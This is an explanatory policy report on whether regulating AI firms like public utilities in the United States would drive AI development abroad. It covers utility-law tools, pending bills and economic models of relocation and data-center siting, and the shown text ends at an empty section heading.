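# Would AI development move abroad if the United States regulated AI firms like public utilities?

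## What utility-style oversight of AI firms would involve, and what could move abroad

Public-utility regulation is the branch of law that governs railways, telephone networks, electricity companies and similar businesses. Most of these firms are private, but they need a licence to operate, and the state limits what they may charge, whom they may turn away and what else they may own. Utility-style oversight would apply such rules to AI firms. In October 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a research center at Vanderbilt University, urged American policymakers to apply tools from this branch of law to artificial intelligence. By late 2026 the idea had reached Congress.

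A standard objection to any strict American rule for AI is that the firms would leave. The usual argument is that software crosses borders freely, money and engineers cross them fairly easily, and other governments want data centers, so a firm that faces a licence requirement or a price ceiling in the United States will move its work to a country that has neither. On this view, the United States would lose the industry without gaining the safety or fair dealing that the rules were for, because the same models would reach the world from somewhere else. Lawyers use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for shifting an activity to another jurisdiction, or restructuring it, to avoid a rule.

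Nobody can directly test the prediction that AI firms would leave under strict rules, because no country has put the makers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) under a full utility regime. The prediction is also vague, since "strict rules" can mean anything from a reporting duty to price controls, and "leave" anything from changing a registered address to vacating a campus.

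### The layers of the AI industry

Lawyers and investors describe the industry as a "stack" of four layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the layers in detail. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The second layer is cloud computing, which means renting out servers in large data centers. The biggest owners, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* puts their combined share of the cloud market at two-thirds. The third layer includes the models, the data that goes into them and the ways outsiders get access to them. Some developers let anyone download a model, while others keep it on their own servers and sell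 access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The top layer is applications such as ChatGPT, the part that most people see.

AI firms operate in more than one layer. According to Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and control applications. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested billions of dollars in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. A rule for one layer will therefore usually affect the others.

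Data centers do two kinds of work for AI, training and inference, and the difference matters for where the work can be located. Training is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips run together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's numerical parameters, or "weights", until it predicts its training data well. The result is a file that a firm can copy to any data center in the world, and customers cannot tell where the model was trained. Inference is the computation that answers users, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. It continues for as long as people use the model and can run in many places at once.

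The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it can draw. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor and enough for roughly 800,000 average American homes. A bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). That threshold is one fortieth of a gigawatt, and developers now plan the largest AI sites in gigawatts.

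### Which businesses became utilities, and why

Public utility regulation predates its use for water and electricity and has covered many other businesses. *AI as a Public Utility* (Ganesh Sitaraman, 2026) lists railways, shipping, airlines, pipelines, the telegraph, broadcasting and banking among the core sectors. It also lists wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers never had a mechanical test for which businesses to regulate as utilities. They reasoned by analogy, and Sitaraman compares the result to a family resemblance.

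Still, the industries regulated this way have features in common. They supply something that other businesses need to do their own work. They usually sell a service, which customers cannot stockpile or resell, and this gives the provider power over the customer. Competition also works poorly in these industries. The reason may be a natural monopoly, where one or a few firms can serve the whole market most cheaply, or a network effect, where the service gains value as more people join. Customers may also find it difficult or expensive to switch suppliers.

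AI models fit the first two descriptions reasonably well. Ramzanali and Rajan report that about half the start-ups in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor, were building AI applications, and that most of those applications ran on someone else's model. There is much more disagreement about whether competition among model developers fails.

Sitaraman also stresses that utility law had aims an investor might welcome: building infrastructure at scale, keeping service continuous, and preventing ruinous competition. These aims complicate the relocation argument, in which regulation is purely a burden. An American electricity company typically accepted a limit on its profits in exchange for an exclusive territory and a fairly dependable return. The proposals for AI so far would mostly impose the obligations without granting an exclusive territory, so AI firms would have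 less reason to accept the bargain than electricity companies did.

### The tools, and what each would mean for an AI firm

The most basic tool is the licence to operate. A railway or electricity company needed a charter or certificate before it could start business, and the regulator could attach conditions. For AI, the government could either license companies, so that an unlicensed firm could not build or sell AI at all, or approve each new model before release and otherwise leave the company alone.

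Price control is the tool that most people associate with utilities. In its classic American form, the regulator works out how much revenue a company may collect in a year:

*allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of the plant)*

Under utility-style regulation, a company with $20 billion of plant, an allowed return of 9 percent and $6 billion of yearly costs, depreciation and taxes may collect $7.8 billion a year, and the regulator sets prices that should bring in that sum. An AI developer under such a rule would have to show the regulator its accounts, and the regulator would have to decide whether a failed training run counts as plant. The price ceiling might not bind. Ramzanali and Rajan noted in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted billions in losses the year before. A ceiling based on cost does not hurt a firm that sells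 below cost, though it would hurt one that expected very large profits later.

Equal treatment, or nondiscrimination, requires a company to offer similar customers the same terms. Just as a railway could not give one oil shipper a secret discount, an AI developer could not give one law-software company faster answers than that company's competitor. The developer could still charge high prices, as long as similar customers paid the same.

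Structural separation goes further than policing favoritism, because it removes the motive. From 1906, federal law barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with a coal mine could not put competing mines at a disadvantage. An equivalent rule for AI would force Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between renting out computing and developing models. It would change the firms' corporate structure more than any of the other tools.

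Interconnection rules required rival telephone companies to carry each other's calls. The counterparts in AI are data portability and interoperability, which would let a customer swap one model or cloud for another without rewriting its software. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that Amazon's cloud division currently charges customers to move their data out but not to move it in.

Finally, a utility has a duty to serve any paying customer in its area, and in many sectors it needed the regulator's permission before it could withdraw a service. An AI firm under that duty could not cut off a customer at will, and might not be free to close its American service either. The duty can conflict with safety, since developers have good reasons to refuse some users. Ramzanali and Rajan would still let firms refuse to deal with terrorists or criminal groups.

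### Who proposes what

Narechania and Sitaraman make the broadest academic case for utility-style regulation. They find concentration at several layers of the AI stack and argue that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust suits, which come after the damage. The utility tools they list are structural separation, interoperability, and rules on nondiscrimination, open access and rates. They would add publicly owned alternatives, industrial policy and cooperative governance. In a later essay, Sitaraman considers which layers warrant regulation and which tool suits each, rather than prescribing one regime for all.

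*AI Neutrality* is narrower and concerns the model layer. Ramzanali and Rajan base their proposal on the "net neutrality" rules for internet providers that the law professor Tim Wu proposed in 2003. A model developer could not "unreasonably or unjustly discriminate" in price, speed or quality among similarly situated users, and its own applications would count as users. Their main case is Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding assistant that ran by default on an Anthropic model. When reports surfaced that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access, and Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help their chief competitor. Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. The episode shows that a developer can use control over access against competitors, though refusing to supply a company that its main rival might buy is not an especially abusive example. The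 important point for relocation is that such a rule would govern the sale of access to models, not their training.

Other proposals focus on cloud computing. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes six measures for it: separation, neutrality, portability and interoperability, critical-infrastructure status, limits on ownership by foreign adversaries, and a duty to check customers' identities. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) object to selective discounts and to providers' power to cut customers off, as Amazon did with the social network Parler in January 2021. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 white paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that Congress consider utility-style regulation and a forced separation of business lines after a financial crash.

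Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the proposal closest to a full utility-style regime. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would come up for reapproval every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Workers and the public interest would each be represented on its board, and it would need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill. It does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a foreign developer with American customers would need a charter, which is close to the most important detail for predicting whether development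 would move abroad.

### The case against treating AI as a utility

The economic objection is that there is no settled monopoly to regulate. According to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Ramzanali and Rajan cite, OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, by which time Anthropic had 40 percent and Google 21. The argument is that if a better model can take away a leader's customers within two years, competition already restrains firms as a regulator would. Models that anyone can download add to that competition. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for some months before the next one takes over, and that a short lead can become a lasting one. The shift in market shares is good evidence against a lasting monopoly so far, but weaker evidence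 of healthy competition, since three firms still took 88 percent of the spending.

Critics also say that the technology changes too fast for rules. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the products change quickly but the structure of the supply chain stays fairly stable. That answer works for rules on separation and equal treatment, which concern structure, but less well for price control. A regulator who took a year or two to decide a case would probably be setting the price of an obsolete model. Licences can also protect the companies that already hold them. Sitaraman acknowledges that some people see the whole field as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the regulated businesses.

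Utility law is also a poor match for much of the current alarm about AI, because it deals with market power and the alarm is about dangerous capabilities. A developer could treat all its customers alike and charge fair prices, yet still release a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The United States has no utility regime for AI firms. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory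 Debt*, 2026). The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. OpenAI also held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request until the administration agreed to it in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this de facto government approval of releases. Six companies have also agreed under a White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

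*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would write oversight into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to utility law because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, although the bill licenses the model rather than the company. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would license only the independent organizations that check developers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains.

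The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a minimum standard that states may exceed. According to Hashim and colleagues, one clause would let the government require developers to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Such limits would apply during training, before there is a product to sell. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

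That comparison does not cover price control, equal treatment, separation of business lines or a duty to serve. The bills take licensing and inspection from utility law but leave out these economic rules. Warner's Secure AI Act is lighter still, since developers would give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release but would not need its approval. Congress may become more receptive in January, when Democrats take over both chambers, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what shape the effort will take.

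State public utility commissions already affect AI firms. They decide on planning and permits for new power infrastructure and on the rates that electricity customers pay, as Marketplace explained in *Little-known regulators play big role in AI data center approval* (2025). NYU's Center on Technology Policy calls them *The Hidden Regulators* of AI. But they regulate the company that sells electricity to the data center, and have no say over which models run inside it, who may use them or at what price. A commission can affect where a firm builds by delaying a site or making it more expensive, but this is not utility-style oversight of AI. Neither is a moratorium, a temporary legal pause such as the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed.

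### Five things that "moving abroad" can mean

People who predict an exodus seldom say what would go. There are at least five possibilities, and the evidence differs for each.

1. The legal seat. The firm reincorporates in another country, or places a foreign parent company above the American one. Its lawyers can do this while hardly anyone changes desks.
2. The training sites. The firm builds or rents the data centers that produce its new models in another country.
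3. The staff. Researchers and engineers emigrate, or the firm does its future hiring abroad.
4. The serving of customers. The firm runs inference from foreign data centers, or withdraws a product from the American market and sells it elsewhere.
5. The growth of foreign rivals at American firms' expense. Nobody moves, but American developers become slower or more expensive, and customers and investment go to competitors in other countries.

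A firm can do any of the first four without the others. For example, it could train models in the Persian Gulf while keeping its staff in San Francisco and its charter in Delaware. The rules would also affect different parts of a firm's business. A neutrality rule governs how a firm serves its customers, so it gives the firm little reason to move a training site. A limit on the growth of capabilities does give it a reason to move one, if the limit applies only within the United States. Structural separation concerns ownership, so the firm's first response would probably be legal.

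Foreign construction alone is weak evidence that regulation is pushing AI development abroad. American firms also build data centers abroad to be close to customers or because power is available there, and they would continue to do so even under very light regulation. A new site in Abu Dhabi counts as relocation only to the extent that the firm would have built it in the United States without the regulation.

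## What economic theory says about rules and relocation

Whether a firm would have built a site in the United States without a regulation depends on what it could earn there and elsewhere. Climate economists have studied this comparison closely because steel and cement companies have long warned that they would leave if governments made them pay for their emissions. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013) state in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* that a firm relocates if its profit at home is smaller than its profit abroad minus the cost of moving.

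### The condition for moving

For an AI firm it is useful to rearrange that condition so that the regulation is alone on one side. The firm moves if

*regulatory cost avoided > cost of moving + advantages lost + penalties for leaving*

All four terms are present values, meaning future sums converted into today's money. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar a year for ten years is worth $6.14 today.

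The regulatory cost avoided includes only the costs that would disappear if the firm moved. The cost of moving is the one-time cost of breaking leases, putting up new buildings, transferring staff and losing months of work. The advantages lost are whatever else made the American location more profitable, such as nearby suppliers or a dependable power supply. A penalty is anything the home government imposes on a firm for leaving, such as an exit tax. Ahlvik and Liski (2019), in *Think global, act local!*, combine the cost of moving and the advantages lost into a single relocation cost. They allow that cost to be negative, since some firms would move without regulation, even if they blame it for the move.

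Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs an AI firm $3 billion a year for ten years. Moving a training site abroad would save only $1 billion a year, because the other $2 billion comes from requirements on the firm's American sales. Those savings are worth $6.1 billion today. Moving would cost $4 billion, and the foreign site would earn $0.5 billion a year less, a loss worth $3.1 billion today. With no penalty, the firm would stay, because the total cost of moving, $7.1 billion, exceeds the savings. If moving saved the full $3 billion a year, the savings would be worth $18.4 billion and the firm would move.

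In Martin and colleagues' model, the government knows a firm's profit at home but not what it would earn abroad or pay to move, so it can only estimate how likely the firm is to leave. This gives firms a reason to exaggerate that likelihood. Martin and colleagues quote the head of the London broker ICAP, who told the BBC that a tax on financial transactions would force his business to move to New York, Singapore or Hong Kong. Politicians had no way to check his claim, and they would have the same difficulty with an AI developer.

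### Rules on sales and rules on sites

The left side of the inequality is often much smaller than the total burden of a rule, because a firm that moves must still follow some rules. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in a country, wherever they make the product, while a place-of-production rule applies only to activity inside the country. Sanna-Randaccio and Sestini (2010), in *The Impact of Unilateral Climate Policy with Endogenous Plant Location*, point out that climate measures aimed at production affect where firms locate, but those aimed at consumption, such as measures on transport emissions, do not.

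Google Books shows how a company can avoid a place-of-production rule. According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025), Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use under American law. European copyright law did not apply to copying done in America, but Europeans could still use the service. Scanning played roughly the same role for Google Books as training does for an AI model.

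The EU's AI Act is mainly a market-access rule, since it can bind any developer whose system affects the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU, so developers still have some reason to train there. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect firms to explore such gaps, and use the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion.

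The utility tools divide as follows.

| Rule | What it applies to | What a firm gains by training abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Price ceiling for American customers | Sales | Nothing |
| Equal treatment of customers | Sales | Nothing |
| Data portability and interoperability | Sales | Nothing |
| Duty to serve American customers | Sales | Nothing, while it still sells in the United States |
| Approval before a model's American release | Sales | Nothing |
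| Licence to train on American soil | Place of production | Freedom from the rule |
| Structural separation | The company | Usually nothing; a new legal seat might help |

The effect of a separation order on relocation would depend on which companies it covered. If Congress applied the order to every company that sells in the United States, a firm that still sold there could not escape it by moving. If it covered only companies incorporated in the United States, a firm might escape it by reincorporating abroad, without moving any chips.

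Price control can also affect location indirectly. When chips are scarce, a ceiling on American prices gives firms a reason to serve foreign customers first. But the classic formula lets a company's revenue rise with the value of its plant, so a regulator that counted only American plant would reward firms for building in the United States.

The wording of a law can matter more than the choice of policy tool. For example, Congress could limit how fast capabilities grow in training runs on American soil, or it could ban the American sale of any model whose developer had exceeded that limit anywhere. Under the sales ban, a firm would gain nothing by moving its training abroad, but regulators would have to verify what happened in foreign data centers, which would be hard. Representative Jayapal's charter proposal does not yet specify which kind of rule it would impose.

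Taxes on electricity or water are clearly place-of-production rules. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that these taxes may lead AI companies to seek out the jurisdiction with the lowest rates and move computation offshore. They also report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. But a firm can avoid a Virginia tax by building in another state, so much of the movement it causes would probably stay inside the country.

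### Pollution havens and footloose industries

The best-known theory of rules and relocation, the pollution haven hypothesis, predicts that freer trade will shift polluting production from rich countries with strict environmental rules to poor countries with lax ones. It grew out of the fight over the North American Free Trade Agreement in the early 1990s, when critics expected dirty factories to move to Mexico. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor 2004) restates a model that Taylor and Brian Copeland had published ten years earlier. In that model, the richer country chooses stricter rules because its people can afford a cleaner environment. The rules make dirty goods more expensive to produce there, so the poorer country produces them once trade opens.

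The result is so clear because the model leaves out every other reason for producing in one place rather than another. Taylor therefore separates the hypothesis from a weaker claim, the pollution haven effect, in which tightening a rule reduces exports of the regulated goods or increases imports of them. Most economic models include that effect. The hypothesis holds only if the effect is strong enough to outweigh differences in skills, capital, infrastructure and everything else.

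A costly rule that applied only to training done in the United States would very likely push some training abroad, since the choice of location will always be close for some projects. That does not imply that the industry would leave, though the debate about AI firms often confuses the two claims. Measured effects of regulation in other industries vary. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) found them small compared with general trends in production, while *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found large and lasting declines at plants under the US Clean Air Act.

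Averages can also hide the effect of regulation on the industries that move most easily. Economists call an industry footloose if it can change location at low cost. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003) found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* that the American industries with the highest pollution-control costs were also the least footloose, so a study that pooled all industries would tend to find little effect. But they found a significant effect on imports in industries that were both polluting and footloose. We therefore can't infer much about AI from reassuring results for cement and steel until we know how footloose AI is.

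In Sanna-Randaccio and Sestini's model, firms with expensive plants tend to stay put in the short run, while the plants still work. Moving everything abroad becomes feasible once the plants reach the end of their lives. Even then, a firm will probably stay if its home market is much larger than the foreign one and its product is expensive to transport. For example, shipping cement to Antwerp from North Africa or from eastern Europe outside the EU can add up to 36 percent to its variable production cost.

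AI training requires an expensive plant and has a large home market. But copying a finished model abroad costs almost nothing, so the size of the American market does little to keep training in the United States. AI chips also become obsolete much sooner than a cement plant, which runs for about 30 years, so AI firms must decide sooner where to reinvest. Inference is somewhat less mobile than training because distance delays the answers. On this theory, power, chips, people or law must be what keeps training in place.

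### Exit, the next investment and foreign rivals

A rule can lead firms to build new sites abroad even if they leave all their existing ones in place. In the invented example, the firm stayed mainly because moving would cost $4 billion. It wouldn't face that cost when planning an additional site of the same size. If building abroad costs only $0.5 billion more than building at home, the firm would save $6.1 billion against total costs of $3.6 billion, so it would build the new site abroad. A penalty of $3 billion would be enough to keep the new site at home.

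Counting the firms that leave a country entirely is therefore a poor way to test whether a rule moves AI development. The industry is growing so quickly that where firms build new sites soon matters more than where their old ones are, and a country could lose much of its share without any site closing.

It could also lose share without any firm moving. Economists use the word "leakage" for the part of a regulated activity that reappears abroad, either through firms that move or through foreign rivals that grow. Sanna-Randaccio and Sestini cite the usual measure for carbon, which is the increase in emissions outside the regulated countries divided by the reduction inside them. The equivalent for AI would be

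*leakage rate = extra training abroad ÷ reduction in training at home*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American rule reduced domestic training by 10 gigawatts and foreign training rose by 4 as a result. The leakage rate would be 40 percent. An opinion article from FII Institute (2026), which promotes investment and so has an interest in the matter, compares heavy local regulation to "squeezing a balloon", meaning that activity suppressed in one place reappears in another. That comparison implies leakage of about 100 percent. The theory doesn't require a rate that high, because some projects that a rule makes unprofitable at home would be unprofitable everywhere else too.

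Penalties for leaving do not affect foreign rivals. An American developer that cannot leave still has to pay to comply with a place-of-production rule, while its foreign competitors do not. A market-access rule puts less pressure on the American developer, because a Chinese or French developer that wants American customers has to comply too. The American developer is then at a disadvantage only if compliance also makes its product worse or more expensive in third countries.

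### Races to the bottom and the Brussels effect

If firms can move, governments may compete for them by weakening their rules in turn, a process known as a race to the bottom. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland reason to demand even less of them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched Ireland's incentives, and other EU countries bore much of the harm.

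Such a race has limits. Taylor describes a model by Elbers and Withagen in which skilled workers leave a polluted country, so lax rules eventually drive away the people the industry needs. This argument also applies to the noise and electricity bills that data centers bring to a town, but it barely applies to a dangerous AI model, which can do harm far from where its developer trained it.

Ahlvik and Liski conclude that for global harms such as climate change, a threat of relocation can justify stricter local rules. A firm that will never cut its emissions does the same damage to the climate wherever it is, so there is little environmental reason to keep it. The firms worth keeping are those that can cut emissions cheaply, and they benefit most from a high price on emissions combined with payments for cutting them. In a simulation for five European industries, the best local carbon price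 was 21 to 31 percent higher than it would have been if firms could not move. For AI, the equivalent would be to reward developers that can take precautions cheaply. But the result depends on the payments, and the current bills in Congress consist mostly of obligations.

The opposite of a race to the bottom is the Brussels effect, in which a large market's strict rules spread because companies prefer to make one product for the whole world. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put it on iPhones everywhere, although it could have kept its own connector for other markets. Rules are more likely to spread this way when separate versions are expensive to make. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected some of the AI Act's requirements to spread, especially those that cost little per unit, make the product seem better, or would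 require a developer to start separate versions early in development. They thought outright prohibitions would mostly not spread, since a firm can obey a ban by withdrawing the product from Europe.

By the same reasoning, American price ceilings would not spread abroad, because a firm can easily charge different prices in different countries. Equal-treatment rules would probably not spread either. Safety testing before release is more likely to spread, because the developer tests the model once and can then sell it anywhere.

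### The choice between arbitrage and fragmentation

Lancieri and colleagues combine these possibilities in a game between governments and companies. A government begins with a rule that covers conduct on its own territory, which is cheapest to enforce. Companies then comply, move the activity abroad while still selling to the same customers, or withdraw from the market. If too many of them move, the government can tolerate it or extend the rule to cover what they do abroad. The United States extended its rules in this way with the CLOUD Act in 2018, after a court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. American companies must now hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

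Extending a rule abroad reduces arbitrage, but if many governments do it, a company has to work out several overlapping sets of obligations, build different versions of its product and give up some of the benefits of scale. Lancieri and colleagues call this division of the world market fragmentation, and they argue that governments have to trade it off against arbitrage. Harmonized rules would avoid both problems, but Lancieri and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on them, because each wants to lead in AI. For the same reason, they think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely. They expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation among allies.

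Their framework is verbal and doesn't estimate the size of any effect. It shows that relocation is only one possible outcome, and Lancieri and colleagues regard evasion as relatively rare even among companies with digital products, partly because those companies know that governments can extend their rules. Fritz and Giardini, who track digital policy worldwide, warn that AI firms may also withdraw from whole markets rather than deal with incompatible rules. American developers would find it much harder to give up the United States than a smaller foreign market.

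Arbitrage has also changed direction before. In a shorter article for ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues describe President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. A strict American regime would remove that incentive to move in before it gave companies a reason to leave.

### Whether predictable rules attract investment

Supporters of regulation sometimes reply that firms mind uncertain rules more than strict ones. An opinion article first published by Observer argues that a founder can plan around a demanding law if it is fixed, but not around a discretionary power that a government might suddenly use. The article offers no data on where firms move.

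This reply works when the expected cost of unpredictable rules abroad exceeds the cost of a licence regime. Suppose the regime costs a new site $1 billion for certain, while a country with no statute carries a 20 percent risk of a sudden shutdown order that would cost $8 billion. The expected cost in the second country is $1.6 billion, so the stricter country is cheaper. If the risk is only 5 percent, the expected cost falls to $0.4 billion, and investors would prefer the country with no statute unless they are unusually afraid of large losses. Predictability is worth money, but a firm can often find a country whose rules are both predictable and light.

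A detailed statute does not guarantee predictability either. Apple and Meta withheld new AI models from Europe, which has the AI Act, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Companies have an interest in giving that explanation, and withholding a product is different from moving a laboratory. Still, the case suggests that a written law is not enough to reassure investors.

Dijkstra, Mathew and Mukherjee (2007), in *Environmental Regulation*, found another reason a firm might choose the stricter country. In their model, a foreign firm moves in, the government responds by raising its pollution tax, and the tax hurts the local competitor more than the newcomer. A large AI developer might accept expensive licensing for a similar reason, if smaller competitors could not afford it. Rules that attract investment this way weaken competition, and utility-style regulation is supposed to protect customers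 from the effects of weak competition.

The reply is most convincing as a comparison with current American practice, such as the sudden restriction on Anthropic's newest models in June. A licensing law with published criteria and deadlines could reduce the risk of sudden restrictions, which would offset part of the law's cost. Price control would be harder to defend on these grounds, because it would reduce a firm's profit even if the firm could predict the loss exactly.

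## What financial models say about where data centers are built

A firm that builds abroad gives up whatever made an American location more profitable, and financial models of data centers estimate some of those advantages in dollars. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates what the same new data center would be worth in ten countries. The data center has not been built yet, so the comparison applies to a firm's next investment and includes no cost of moving.

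### How the Carnegie model works

The hypothetical site draws 100 megawatts and belongs to a hyperscaler, which funds it from its own cash flow. It uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, the most common choice for very large AI sites in 2026. The ten countries are Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

For each country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate what the site costs to build, equip and run, how long it takes to start up, and how much tax the owner pays. Revenue comes from renting out the chips. They assume each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time, for an average of $7 an hour. At full capacity, the site initially brings in nearly $200 million a month. Rents then fall as better chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.

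They discount each year's cash flow at 6 percent after inflation, roughly what capital costs large technology companies. The result is the site's life-cycle value, meaning what it should earn over its life, net of costs, in today's money:

*life-cycle value = discounted cash flow over twelve years + discounted terminal value*

The terminal value is what the site is worth after those twelve years, calculated as eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. An American site has a life-cycle value of about $10 billion.

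The model has two versions of the power supply. In one, the owner generates electricity on site with gas until the grid connection is ready. In the other, the chips don't run until that connection is ready. The main results average the two.

### The ranking of countries

The UAE ranks first, and a site there is worth about 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth, and Germany is last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the order largely to how quickly projects start operating. A typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

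Speed explains Germany's position better than the UAE's. In the model, a three-month delay lowers the value of an American site by 1.8 percent, so a two-month head start should be worth little more than 1 percent. Most of the UAE's lead must come from something else, perhaps taxes.

The UAE probably has no overall cost advantage over the United States in building and running data centers. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that a 100-megawatt site costs about the same to build and operate in either country, because cheaper energy in the United States offsets higher building costs. The comparison leaves out differences in how long a large site waits for a grid connection, and it relies on sparse data because nobody had yet built a site that large in the UAE. If the comparison is roughly right, American firms are interested in the UAE for other reasons,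 such as subsidies, business opportunities or a hedge against delays at home.

The Carnegie ranking also leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat separately. In their short-war scenario, Emirati projects take six months longer, construction costs excluding computing equipment rise 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. The Emirati site is then worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In their prolonged-war scenario, the delay is one year and the extra costs double. The Emirati site is then worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE drops to sixth. These scenarios are rough, but they show that a foreign site can lose its advantage for reasons unrelated to American law.

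### What each change costs an American site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also changed one assumption at a time for the American site. The percentages here are shares of the site's $10 billion life-cycle value.

| Change | Loss in value ($ million) | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 | 8.8% |
| 12-month delay | 543 | 5.4% |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4.4% |
| 6-month delay | 353 | 3.5% |
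| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 | 3.4% |
| 3-month delay | 178 | 1.8% |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | 172 | 1.7% |
| Price of gas turbines doubles (on-site power only) | 168 | 1.7% |
| Loss of immediate tax deduction for equipment | 61 | 0.6% |
| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | 60 | 0.6% |
| 5 percent tariff on servers, 60 percent of it passed on | 43 | 0.4% |

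A year's delay therefore costs roughly $550 million, more than doubling the electricity price would. Nearly all of that loss comes from discounting. At 6 percent, $10 billion a year from now is worth $9.43 billion today, or $570 million less. In the model, a delayed site still earns its twelve years of revenue, but a year later. A frontier AI developer also risks a competitor training a better model during the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe that risk, but discounting doesn't capture it, so their figure is probably too low for such a developer.

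*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of delay around three times as high per megawatt as the Carnegie model's. It counts every hour that a chip waits for power as lost rent, at $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's older H100 chip. A year's wait for 100,000 chips, which need a site of about 131 megawatts, therefore costs $2.1 billion before discounting. This estimate suits a firm that already has its chips, but firms usually receive them at the end of construction, so the Carnegie estimate usually fits better.

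### Why land, labor and cooling matter little

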